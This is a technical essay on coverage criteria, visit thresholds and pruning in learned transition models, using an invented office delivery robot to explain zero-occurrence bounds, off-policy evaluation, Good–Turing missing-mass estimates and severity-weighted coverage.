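# Coverage criteria for learned models and what they guarantee about unobserved behaviour

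## Learned models, visit counts and three kinds of unobserved behaviour

To build a learned model, an engineer records how a system behaves, and a procedure turns the records into numbers that describe the system or drive it. Engineers use such models to check robots, driving software and agents built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), because nobody can write down by hand how these systems will act. The records are finite, so someone has to decide when there are enough of them. Engineers often use coverage to decide, accepting a model as well supported if the data contain each state of the system at least a minimum number of times, called the visit threshold. They remove states below the threshold from the model, which is called pruning. It is much less obvious what meeting the threshold guarantees about behaviour that the data do not contain.

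In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels through an office building, and its operator logs 1,000 independent runs. The log contains 40 distinct states, of which 28 occur in at least 5 runs, 6 in two to four runs, and 6 in exactly one. "Wet floor" occurs once in each of 4 runs, and the robot stopped every time and never drove on. The operator sets the visit threshold at 5 runs, which removes "wet floor" and eleven other states.

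### States, actions and traces

A state describes the situation at one step, in as much detail as the modeller chooses, such as "at the lift" or "wet floor". An action is something the system can do in a state. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose an action in each state. A trace is a step-by-step record of one run.

Markov chains and Markov decision processes (MDPs) describe how such a system moves between states. In a Markov chain, the system moves from state s to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s), regardless of how it reached s. In an MDP, the agent first picks an action from the set enabled in s, denoted Act(s) in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026). The environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends on both the state and the action. Fixing a policy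 settles every choice and turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

Collapsing an MDP into a Markov chain by fixing a policy removes the outcomes of actions the policy never takes. In an MDP of the robot, the state "wet floor" has two actions, stopping and driving on, each with its own distribution over next states. Under the policy "always stop on a wet floor", the chain keeps only the distribution for stopping. The robot is still physically able to drive on, but the chain doesn't describe what would happen if it did.

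### Estimating a transition model by counting

The probabilities in a learned chain come from counts. Write N(s) for the number of recorded departures from state s, and N(s, s′) for the number of those that led directly to s′. The estimate is

P̂(s′ | s) = N(s, s′) / N(s).

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits chains to the traces of language-model agents, rightly calls this "a counting problem". *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to predict when an agent is heading for an unsafe state. In its model of a household agent, the probability of moving from a state where the agent is in the kitchen with the stove off to one where the stove is on is 31/184, or 16.85%.

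An MDP needs finer counts. N(s, a) is the number of times the system took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times s′ followed. There are now two things to estimate:

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s), the policy, and

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a), the effect of the action.

Suppose all four of the robot's stops led to the same next state, "halted". The learned chain then moves from "wet floor" to "halted" with probability 4/4 = 1. The estimated policy stops with probability 4/4 and drives on with probability 0/4. The formula for the effect of driving on gives 0/0, which is undefined.

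*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that the chain built from a trace's transition counts is the one most likely to have generated that trace, up to states that the chain cannot reach. This chain contains only the states and transitions in the trace, because any probability given to an unseen transition would have to come out of the transitions that did occur, making the trace less probable. An unseen transition has probability zero because that fits the trace best, so the zero is not evidence that the transition is impossible. Wang and colleagues warn that sparse or biased traces can make reachable states look unreachable.

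A common repair is Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant, usually 1, to every count before dividing. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* the purpose is to keep some probability for "unobserved but plausible exits" from a state. With m intermediate states and two ways for a run to end, success and failure, the estimate becomes

P̂(s′ | s) = (N(s, s′) + 1) / (N(s) + m + 2).

If we apply this to the wet floor and treat all 40 of the robot's states as intermediate, the move to "halted", which followed all four visits, gets (4 + 1)/(4 + 42) = 5/46, about 11%. The 41 unobserved destinations share the other 89%. Wang and colleagues reduce this effect by adding the constant only to transitions that the rules of the domain allow (a collision, for instance, cannot turn into an arrival). If the rules allowed three successors of "wet floor", "halted" would get 5/7, about 71%. The estimate has changed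 from 100% to 11% to 71% with no new observations. This is the best reason for a visit threshold, because when visits are few, the estimate depends more on the modeller's convention than on the log.

No smoothing rule can recover the effect of an action that nobody took, so the modeller has to supply it. *StateCraft* (2026), which uses logs of navigation through a computer's folders, treats unobserved transitions as self-loops, so the simulated user stays in the same state. This works for comparing ways of exploring folders, but it leaves out dialog boxes that trap the user, as *StateCraft* acknowledges. Applied to the robot, the same convention would treat driving on over a wet floor as harmless. A cautious modeller could instead assume that it leads straight to "collision", and the log would be consistent with either assumption.

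Counting also relies on assumptions about the runs. The chain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* is first-order, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state, and its probabilities stay constant during a run. The procedure checks both assumptions statistically. If a robot leaves a puddle with wet wheels and skids three states later, the first-order assumption fails unless the state includes "wet wheels". Where the analysis treats repeated runs as separate trials, the runs must also be independent. Visits within one run usually are not independent. A robot that waits thirty steps for a lift adds thirty visits but only one encounter, so the operator's threshold counts runs. For the wet floor, both ways of counting give the same result.

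Finally, the same robot behaviour can produce different visit counts, depending on how the modeller divides it into states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* groups similar steps with a clustering algorithm, whereas Wang and colleagues describe each situation by a list of yes-or-no conditions chosen with the help of domain experts. If the modeller merges "wet floor" with a common state such as "obstacle ahead", the merged state easily passes the threshold of 5 and stays in the model, but the model no longer distinguishes wet floors. If the modeller instead splits "wet floor" into wet tiles and wet carpet, the counts fall further.

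### What it means to cover a learned model

Software testers used coverage long before anyone applied it to learned models. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) quotes Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, who define a coverage criterion as one or more rules that set "specific test requirements" for a set of tests. The rules must describe those requirements completely and unambiguously. For an ordinary program, one such rule is that the tests execute every statement at least once, and coverage is the share of statements they execute.

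The items to be covered depend on the kind of learned model. The robot's transition model describes how a system behaves, and "covered" refers to the data the model was learned from. A state is covered if it appears often enough in the log. A much stricter criterion requires the same for every state–action pair or every transition, since a state can occur in 900 runs while one of its available actions is never taken there.

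A learned policy determines what to do, regardless of what may follow. It covers a state if the training record holds enough experience of that state to base a choice on. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) describes a decision system with explicit thresholds for this. By default, the system needs a count of at least 2 to use a series of states as a reference and at least 1 to consider a transition. If it finds no suitable match, it chooses a random action. A robot built this way with a threshold of 5 could find no match for the wet floor and choose randomly between stopping and driving on, even though all its records of a wet floor show stopping.

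Neural networks have no table of states in which to count visits. Coverage for them usually describes the tests run on the finished network; neuron coverage, for example, is the proportion of neurons that the tests activate beyond a set level. States can still be defined for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next. *DeepCruiser* (2018) builds an abstract state-transition model of the trained network and measures how many of the model's states and transitions a set of test sequences exercises. DeepStellar, a related method, also has criteria for rarely visited states and infrequent transitions, according to the summary in *DeepCover* (2024). A state is covered in this sense if a test has reached it, however little training data informed the network's behaviour there, so "covered" can mean either that tests reached a state or that training data did.

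*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) distinguishes a criterion used as a measurement, which assigns a test set a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1, from one used as a stopping rule, which returns only true or false. Any measurement can be turned into a stopping rule by choosing a cut-off r and treating the test set as adequate if its degree is at least r. A rule for accepting a learned model can take the same form. For example, the operator might accept the robot's model if at least 90% of its states occur in 5 or more runs.

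Whether a model passes a rule that requires every state to meet the visit threshold depends on which states are counted. Of the 40 states in the log, 28 meet the threshold, so coverage is 70% and the model fails. If the operator prunes the other twelve, coverage is 28/28 and the model passes, even though it has no new data and contains fewer states. A model cannot fail such a rule if the operator first prunes it at the same threshold.

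Even before pruning, adding a test can lower coverage if the list of states is drawn from the log. Kim and colleagues require coverage to be monotone, so that adding tests never lowers it. If the robot makes one more run through familiar states and one new state, and the run brings no other state up to the threshold, coverage falls from 28/40 to 28/41, because the list now includes a state that the operator did not know was missing. Writing the list before looking at the log avoids this. The yes-or-no conditions of Wang and colleagues make this possible in principle, since n conditions define at most 2ⁿ combinations whether or not any trace reaches them. However, their learned chain contains only the states that occur in the collected traces.

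Coverage also does not measure whether the behaviour was good. The robot's count for "at the lift" goes up by one whether it enters cleanly or hits the door. Zhu and colleagues point out that, for programs, someone must check the outputs against the specification, but the result does not affect the measured adequacy. They also concede that the exact relation between a criterion and the reliability of software that satisfies it "remains unclear".

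### What the log can leave out

The simplest gap is a state that never occurs in the log. The building may have a ramp down to a loading bay that none of the 1,000 deliveries used. The log then has no record of the ramp, so there is no visit count to compare with a threshold. A rule about visit counts can cover the ramp only if someone adds it to the list from another source, such as a floor plan.

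A rare outcome can be missing from the log even when the state and the action are both in it. The robot stopped on a wet floor four times and came to rest each time, but a fifth stop might end in a skid. This problem remains even with many visits. If an action goes wrong once in 10,000 times and the log holds 900 independent instances of it, the chance that all 900 went well is 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 91%. The model would therefore most likely omit the failure, even though 900 visits would meet almost any visit threshold.

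Driving on over a wet floor is a third kind of unobserved behaviour, an untaken action. The robot was in the state and the action was available, but the robot did not choose it. Both the action's propensity (the probability that the robot drives on when it meets a wet floor) and its consequence (what happens if it does) are unknown. The counts give a ratio of 0/4 for the propensity, though four encounters are weak evidence. They give only 0/0 for the consequence, because the robot never took the action.

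More logging helps with some of these gaps much more than others. Further runs under the same conditions will reach some of the missing states and eventually produce some of the rare outcomes. But if the robot's policy is always to stop on a wet floor, even a million further runs won't show what happens when it drives on.

Pruning leaves the model's reader with less information than the log contained. The log recorded that wet floors exist and that the robot stopped on them. The pruned model omits both the wet floor and the ramp, so a reader can't tell a state that the robot met four times from one that it never met. The operator now has a model of 28 states, each backed by at least 5 runs. What can the operator conclude from those 1,000 runs about driving on over a wet floor?

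## What visit counts show about an action that was never taken

The operator can use the 1,000 runs to put an upper limit on how likely the robot is to drive on over a wet floor, but can learn nothing from them about what would happen if it did. The argument "the robot has never driven on over a wet floor, so that isn't a hazard" is therefore mistaken, because the rarity of an action isn't evidence that the action is harmless.

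### How likely the robot is to drive on

Suppose the robot drives on with the same probability p each time it meets a wet floor, independently of the other times. The chance that it stops n times in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long series of stops improbable, so the operator can fix a small probability δ, usually 5%, and rule out every p for which the chance of n stops falls below δ. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives

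p_max = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the zero-occurrence bound at confidence level 1 − δ. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives it from the same equation and then simplifies it. For small p, the bound is close to −ln(δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and states it for n above 30. The rule is crude for smaller n. For the robot's four encounters it gives 75%, while the exact formula gives 53%, and for two encounters it gives 150%.

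The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The robot drove on over a wet floor in 0 of 1,000 runs, so with 95% confidence it does so in at most 0.30% of runs. But it encountered a wet floor only 4 times, so at the same confidence level, its probability of driving on when it meets one may be as high as 53%. Both bounds are correct, but the per-run bound is low mainly because the robot seldom met a wet floor in this building. If a new cleaning schedule put a wet floor in its way in half of all runs, the 0.30% bound would no longer apply. The 53% bound would still hold if the robot's policy stayed the same and the new wet floors resembled the old ones, but the robot could then drive on in as many as 26% of runs.

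To bring the propensity bound down to 1%, the operator needs 299 encounters with a wet floor, and the robot must stop every time. At four wet floors per 1,000 runs, that takes about 75,000 ordinary runs. Wetting the floor on purpose would be much quicker, as long as the staged puddles look the same to the robot as real ones.

The bound loosens further if the operator makes such a claim about many state–action pairs at once. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. With 50 independent pairs, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of pairs so that all 50 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. With δ = 0.001 for each pair, the bound after 30 visits rises from 9.5% to 21%.

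| Visits without the action | 95% bound for one pair | 95% bound for 50 pairs at once | Ordinary runs needed for that many wet floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 10 | 26% | 50% | 2,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 7,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% | 25,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 75,000 |

A state that just meets the operator's threshold of 5 visits is therefore compatible with a 45% propensity for an action never logged there. A threshold of 5 can't support a claim that the robot will not take a particular action.

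The number of pairs in the correction has to include every pair the operator would have reported on, not just those with a count of zero. If the operator checked 200 pairs and 50 had no occurrences, the divisor is 200. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) illustrates the general problem with simulations. When the signal was weak, ordinary 90% intervals for quantities chosen after looking at the data contained the true value much less than 90% of the time.

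Painsky also derives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, for data in which every trial has exactly one outcome, such as deliveries sorted by destination. For 1,000 deliveries, it gives 95% confidence that no destination missing from the log has a probability above about 0.78%, however many unused destinations the building has. The Bonferroni correction can give a tighter bound when the list of possible destinations is short (0.69% for 50 destinations), but it requires knowing the length of the list.

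These bounds assume independent trials under one unchanged policy. If the operator updated the robot's software halfway through the log, only the later encounters count towards the new policy. Four wet floors in the same corridor on the same morning are closer to one independent encounter than to four. If the robot's choice is not random, p is the share of wet floors whose details, such as lighting or the size of the puddle, would make it drive on. The bounds then hold only if the encounters in the log are a fair sample of those details.

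The 95% confidence level applies across all the logs a robot could produce, but may not hold within the logs where it never drove on. A robot whose true propensity to drive on is 60% has a 2.6% chance of stopping four times in a row, and whenever it does, the operator reports an upper limit of 53% and is wrong. Painsky cites a proof by Benjamini and Yekutieli that no method can guarantee its confidence level within whatever cases are selected using the data.

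The 53% limit is not a forecast. For a single best guess, the operator needs a prior, a distribution over p that expresses what was known before the log. Laplace smoothing, which is equivalent to a uniform prior, adds one to each of the two action counts and gives 1/6, or 17%. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, adds one half to each and gives 10%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to put real knowledge into the prior, and warns that a 95% limit adopted out of caution may backfire in later decision calculations. This can happen when several limits are combined, because the result is more pessimistic than the stated 5% level, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. Adding the limits for ten rare hazards, for example, assumes that all ten risks are at their upper limits at once.

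An operator who can inspect the policy may not need counts. If the robot's software computes a probability for each action, an engineer can feed it sensor recordings from wet floors and read off the probability of driving on. But even if that probability is exactly zero, what would happen if the robot drove on is still unknown.

### Why no count settles the consequence

Consider two buildings that are identical except for what happens when the robot drives on over a wet floor. In the first it always crosses safely, and in the second it always collides with something. The robot follows the same policy in both and never drives on. Given its starting state, the probability of any particular trace is a product with one pair of factors for each step:

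π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The buildings differ only in P(s′ | wet floor, drive on), which is not a factor in the probability of any log the robot can produce. Every possible log, however long, therefore has the same probability in both buildings. Anything the operator computes from a log, including visit counts, estimated transition probabilities and coverage, also has the same distribution in both. If a procedure declares driving on safe with probability q in the first building, where it is safe, it does so with probability q in the second, where it is not. Its error rates are 1 − q and q, which add up to 1, so it does no better than a coin toss that ignores the log.

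Even if the robot sometimes drives on, the operator's 1,000 recorded runs don't distinguish the buildings, because they don't contain that action and are equally probable in both. A future log may contain it and so distinguish them. Someone who thought before seeing the current log that driving on was 80% likely to end in a collision has no reason to change that estimate, unless something links driving on to behaviour that the log does contain.

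The same problem arises in off-policy evaluation, which uses data recorded under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. The usual methods require overlap, meaning that in every situation the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) drop this requirement in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They split the new policy's value into a part that the data identify and a part from untaken actions that "is not identified", and they report a range for the second part instead of an estimate.

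The range is easy to work out if we assume only that outcomes lie between known limits. Suppose the operator is considering a faster policy that keeps driving over every wet floor, and scores a collision there as 1 and any other outcome as 0. In the log, 0.4% of runs met a wet floor, so the new behaviour would add between 0 and 0.4 percentage points to the robot's collision rate. If half of all runs met one, it would add between 0 and 50 points. The range is valid, but its width depends only on how often the situation arises. When the situation is rare enough, the range may be all the operator needs.

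### Assumptions that allow an inference

Narrowing the range requires an assumption that connects the untaken action to something the robot has done. Khan and colleagues mainly assume smoothness, meaning that an action's expected outcome differs between two situations by at most L times the distance between them (the L-Lipschitz condition). Suppose the robot also records water depth and has often driven through films up to 1 mm deep, with collisions in 2% of crossings at that depth. The water on a wet floor is 3 mm deep. If each extra millimetre can change the collision probability by at most 5 percentage points, the probability of a collision when driving on over a wet floor is at most 12%. If the limit is 20 points per millimetre, it is at most 42%.

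In two partly synthetic tests, Khan and colleagues obtained valid bounds that were tighter than those from bounded outcomes alone. Their method still requires domain knowledge to choose which features measure the distance between situations and how large L should be. They suggest varying L to see how far the conclusion depends on it. If the recorded outcomes change faster than L allows, then L is too small, but the data can't show that L is large enough beyond the recorded range. For example, tyres might grip well in up to 2 mm of water and then lose contact with the floor. A log that stops at 1 mm would show only a gentle slope, with no sign of the later loss of contact.

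A stronger assumption is that two actions share the same probabilities. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, start from a parametric MDP, in which the modeller labels each transition with a formula instead of a number. A component that fails with the same unknown probability in several configurations has the same label in each. Their method treats state–action pairs with identical sets of labels as a single pair and pools the counts:

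P̂(s′ | s, a) = (count of all transitions labelled like s, a, s′) / (count of all pairs labelled like s, a).

Suppose the robot has crossed a wet mat at the entrance 200 times and skidded on 6 of them. The modeller has labelled skidding x and not skidding 1 − x, both on the mat and on a wet floor. Pooling then gives an estimate of 6/200, or 3%, for a skid when driving on over a wet floor, and raises that state-action pair's count from 0 to 200. Without pooling, the basic learned model that Engelen and colleagues use would disable driving on in that state, because it has no data for it. The method pools two pairs only if their full sets of labels match. If driving on over a wet floor could also end with the robot stuck, which can't happen on the mat, the method would keep the two pairs apart.

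Engelen and colleagues tested pooling as part of a method that computes an improved policy from an old policy's log. In two of their simulated environments, a grid world and a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100. In three environments, the new policy did worse than the old one on some randomly generated data sets, and pooling made the losses more severe because one wrong estimate affected several state–action pairs. Raising the visit threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in the rock-paper-scissors game.

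Those losses arose from chance errors in estimates of quantities that really were shared. A false label is more serious because more data makes it worse. If a wet mat grips better than wet tiles, another 10,000 crossings of the mat will produce a very precise estimate of the wrong probability, and the pair will pass any visit threshold. The mistake can't be detected from the log, which contains no crossings of wet tiles. Evidence for the assumption has to come from outside the log, such as from friction measurements on both surfaces.

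Sometimes it is enough to know which outcomes are possible, without their probabilities. Engelen and colleagues compute the best and worst value obtainable from each state by letting an imaginary helper or opponent choose every outcome. Suppose stopping always leads to a late delivery worth 6 points, while driving on leads either to an on-time delivery worth 10 or to a collision worth −100. Driving on is then worth between −100 and 10 points, so it could be better or worse than stopping. If its best outcome were instead a return to the depot worth 5, stopping would be better whatever the probabilities, and the operator could exclude driving on from any new policy without having observed it once. This method requires a complete list of outcomes, and it shows only what the robot should do. It does not prevent a software fault from making the robot drive on.

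### How much the log has missed

The log has no visit count for the ramp to the loading bay, but it contains information about how much is missing in total.

Statisticians call the total probability of kinds not yet observed the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces its estimation to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimator uses only the singletons, the kinds that occur exactly once. If we take one run at random out of the robot's log and treat it as the next run, it brings a new state only if it contains a state found in no other run. The log has 6 such states in 1,000 runs, so the removed run brings 6/1,000 = 0.006 new states on average. The Good–Turing estimate for the real next run is the same number, f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of runs.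 With only six singletons, this estimate is rough, and it is not an upper confidence limit.

The 0.006 is an expected number of new states, which is not quite a probability, because one run can visit several. In an example program from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the 100th run enters a long unexplored branch, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme adapt a method by Ma and Chao to count the runs that contain at least one singleton instead, and their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. The chance that the robot's next run finds something new is about 0.6% if its six singletons came from six different runs, and about 0.1% if they all came from one.

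Counting runs instead of steps also matters here because independent runs avoid a difficulty with Good–Turing. *Just Wing It* (2024) reports that researchers have shown Good–Turing to work on a single Markov sequence only under restrictive conditions.

The operator can apply the same method to state–action pairs. Driving on over a wet floor would be a new pair, so its propensity is part of the missing mass that the method estimates. But the estimate can't be divided among particular actions, and it applies only to the policy that produced the log. If that policy never drives on over a wet floor, the action adds nothing to the missing mass, even though a new policy might take it on its first run.

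### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers already use this estimate to decide when to stop. A fuzzer automatically generates very large numbers of test inputs and runs a program on them to look for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like sampling animals to find out how many species live in a forest. Each input is an animal, and the path it takes through the program is its species. If no bug has appeared so far, the residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers one. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug counts as a new species, so the residual risk can't be higher than the probability of finding a new species of any kind.

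In Böhme's main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library, libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimated risk of 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours it had run 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Böhme also used the numbers of paths that occurred once and twice to estimate how many paths remained. By this estimate, AFL had found about 78% of the paths within its reach after 12 hours and 98% after 24.

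For a failure that the tester can name and detect, the zero-occurrence bound is often much tighter than the Good–Turing figure. If 63.6 million independent inputs produced no crash, the crash probability would be below 0.05 in a million with 95% confidence, compared with a Good–Turing figure of 7 in a million. By the same bound, if the robot's log contains no collision, collisions happen in at most 0.30% of runs, which is half the Good–Turing figure. But Good–Turing also covers new behaviour that nobody has named, such as a first trip down the ramp.

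The Good–Turing estimate tends to be too high in fuzzing, which wastes testing time but overstates the remaining risk rather than understating it. Lee and Böhme compared it with their run-based method on eight programs. For the database program SQLite, the true probability of finding something new fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. Their estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and the Good–Turing estimate after 356 minutes. Even the better estimate is a loose upper bound on the probability of finding a bug, since most new behaviour is harmless. On four programs with known bugs, it was about 40 to 350 times the actual probability.

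The estimate can underestimate the risk when testing adapts to what it finds. AFL keeps inputs that reached new code and makes variants of them, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise over time. In Böhme's 2018 experiments with AFL, the estimates were reasonably accurate. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when fuzzing is adaptive. An operator who sends the robot back to explore wherever it met something surprising, or retrains it while the log is still growing, creates the same bias.

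A change in conditions after the log ends also invalidates the estimate. Böhme limits his claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the security version to an attacker with resources similar to or fewer than the tester's. For the robot, the 0.006 applies only to runs drawn from the same mix of deliveries as the first 1,000, so it would no longer apply if a tenant moved into the loading bay next month.

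### Why the estimate has to come before pruning

Böhme's main hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare species already found. A visit threshold removes these rare species from the data. When the operator prunes every state that occurs in fewer than 5 runs, all six singletons disappear, and the Good–Turing estimate from the remaining 28 states is 0/1,000. This suggests that the next run will reach no new states, although the operator has learned nothing more about the building.

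Lee and Böhme identify this danger in their own method, which drops some parts of a program from the record to save memory. They prove that it is safe to drop a part if, whenever it is a singleton, the same run contains another singleton, because the run then still counts. They warn that dropping parts arbitrarily could lead to an underestimate and "a false sense of program safety". Pruning by visit count fails their condition because it removes every singleton together with its companions.

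The remedy takes almost no effort. Before pruning, the operator should record how many states occurred in exactly one run, how many runs contained such a state, and how many runs there were in total. These three numbers are enough for both estimates, and the operator can include them with the model whatever happens to the rare states.

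## Setting the threshold and treating what falls below it

From the same 1,000 runs, the operator can estimate that the robot keeps driving over a wet floor in anywhere from 0% to 0.4% of runs, depending on how the model treats states below the visit threshold. Which states fall below it depends on how the modeller first divided situations into states and on the threshold itself.

### Dividing situations into states

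Merging states raises visit counts, and it can also make an action look well tested in a state where the robot never took it. Suppose the log contains "obstacle ahead" in 300 runs and "wet floor" in 4 others. The robot drove on around the obstacle without a collision in 120 of the 300 runs and stopped in the other 180. It never drove on over a wet floor. If the modeller merges the two states, the merged state occurs in 304 runs, and driving on has a count of 120 with no collisions. For wet floors, the estimated propensity to drive on rises from 0/4 to 120/304, or 39%, and the estimated probability of a collision when driving on goes from undefined to zero. The model no longer shows that driving on over a wet floor is untested.

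The merge relies on an unstated assumption that driving on has the same effect in both situations. Engelen and colleagues' pooling relies on the same kind of assumption, but the modeller has to write it down as a label, which a reviewer can question.

Splitting has the opposite effect. If three of the four wet floors were tiles and one was carpet, the 95% bound on the robot's propensity to keep driving rises from 53% to 63% for wet tiles and to 95% for wet carpet.

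Merging can still be worth the loss of detail. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build finite-state machines (models made of states and labelled moves between them) from the traces of language-model agents. They put two situations in the same state whenever the last recorded activity, such as "search" or "edit", matches. For SWE-agent, a coding agent with 2,000 recorded runs, this gives 25 states. RPNI, an older algorithm that merges far less on such data, gives 59,510. Each of RPNI's states has so few visits that it predicted the next step worse than a method that ignored the state.

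The usual measure of fit may not show what a merge has lost. Cho and colleagues measure replay fitness, the share of steps in new runs that the machine can follow. When they tried cruder labels that recorded only who produced a step (the user, the agent or a tool), fitness stayed at 0.999 or higher. But on four datasets where the cruder labels distinguished at most three activities, predictions of which runs would fail got worse by 0.05 to 0.20, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, if a modeller labelled the robot's states by its last action, wet floors and dry corridors would both be labelled "driving", and the model would probably still fit the log very well.

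Two situations belong in one state only if each available action has the same relevant effects in both. For an action that was never taken, the modeller has to decide this from information outside the log, preferably before seeing the counts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that dividing situations too coarsely can bias their risk estimates and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error.

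### Choosing the visit threshold

The operator's threshold of 5 is a rule of thumb, and such rules are common. Small logs can still be useful. Wang and colleagues collected 30 runs per scenario, although by their analysis certifying the models would take at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. Their monitor still gave a warning before the violation in all seven driving scenarios, but at the setting that produced no false alarms, the shortest warning came 0.01 seconds ahead.

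Near the threshold, chance largely determines which states are kept. If wet floors occur in 0.4% of runs, a new log of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing at least 5 runs with wet floors. The operator would keep the state in that case and delete it otherwise, although the building and the robot are the same.

It is better to start from the claim that the operator wants to make. If the claim is that the robot's propensity for a particular untaken action is at most p, the zero-occurrence bound gives the threshold directly:

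n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 10% at 95% confidence, the threshold is 29 visits, or 66 if the operator makes the claim about 50 state–action pairs at once.

A claim about transition probabilities needs a different threshold, which can vary from state to state. Wang and colleagues take theirs from earlier work on learning Markov chains. For a state with at most two successors, the main part of the formula is

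n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [¼ − (|½ − p̂| − ⅔ε)²],

where ε is the tolerated error, p̂ is the share of departures that went to one of the successors, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. With 40 states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a state whose departures all led to the same successor needs 92 visits, and one whose departures split evenly needs 363, because an even split is harder to estimate precisely. The full formula multiplies these numbers by a factor that allows for small errors adding up over a run. In Wang and colleagues' household tasks, this factor ranged from about 1.2 to about 280,000.

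The operator also needs to know how many runs it takes to reach a threshold. Cho and colleagues calculate how many it takes to see every transition once. If a transition occurs in a run with probability at least p_min, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is at most e^(−N·p_min). With r transitions, the chance of missing at least one is at most r times that, and setting this equal to δ gives

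N = ln(r/δ) / p_min.

For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the required number of runs is 693. But the paper's method then drops any transition that occurred exactly once, unless it is the only way out of its state. By the same reasoning, the chance that some transition occurs in fewer than two of the 693 runs could be as high as 39%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes about 920 runs.

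The number of runs should therefore be large enough for a state to reach the threshold count, not just to appear once. A state that occurs in 0.4% of runs needs about 2,300 runs to have a 95% chance of reaching the operator's threshold of 5.

### Weighting by severity

A uniform threshold requires the same amount of evidence whether a mistake would delay a parcel or injure someone. It also tends to remove rare states that matter. In Cho and colleagues' SWE-agent data, 16 of the 25 states occurred only in failed runs, and all 16 were rare. Chance may explain part of this, since about 84% of the runs failed. If each of the 16 states had occurred in one randomly chosen run, there would be about a 6% chance that all of them occurred in failed runs.

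Brandán Briones, Brinksma and Stoelinga, in *A Semantic Framework for Test Coverage*, weight coverage by severity instead of frequency. Their weighted fault model f gives every possible sequence of events σ a number f(σ), which is 0 if the sequence is correct and larger the worse the error. The coverage of a set of tests is then

(sum of f(σ) over the sequences in the tests) / (sum of f(σ) over all sequences).

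The total weight of all possible errors has to be finite, so the model either excludes sequences beyond a fixed length or gives later errors less weight. In one small example, an MP3 player playing a song unprompted is an error of weight 10, and staying silent after the user presses "play" is an error of weight 5. One test detects errors with a total weight of 5, and another detects different errors with a total weight of 15. All errors in sequences of up to three steps have a total weight of 55, so together the tests cover 20/55, or 36%.

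Someone who knows the application has to supply these weights. Brandán Briones and colleagues point out that the same bug can matter far more in a nuclear power plant than in an electronic game, and a model of behaviour doesn't contain that information. But the weights make coverage depend on what the system does rather than on how someone drew the model. If the robot's modeller splits one common state into two identical copies, ordinary state coverage can rise from 28/40 to 29/41, while severity-weighted coverage stays the same.

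A simplified version for the robot gives "wet floor" a weight of 10 and the other 39 states a weight of 1. Coverage at the threshold of 5 is then 28/49, or 57%, compared with 70% unweighted. If the operator instead weighted states by frequency, and the 28 common states appeared in an average of 300 runs each, coverage would be above 99%.

The operator can also set the threshold according to severity. Suppose they tolerate a propensity of up to 50% for an untaken action whose worst outcome has weight 1, and divide that limit by the weight for worse outcomes. The threshold is then 5 visits if the action can only delay a parcel (weight 1), 59 if it can destroy one (weight 10) and 299 if it can injure someone (weight 50).

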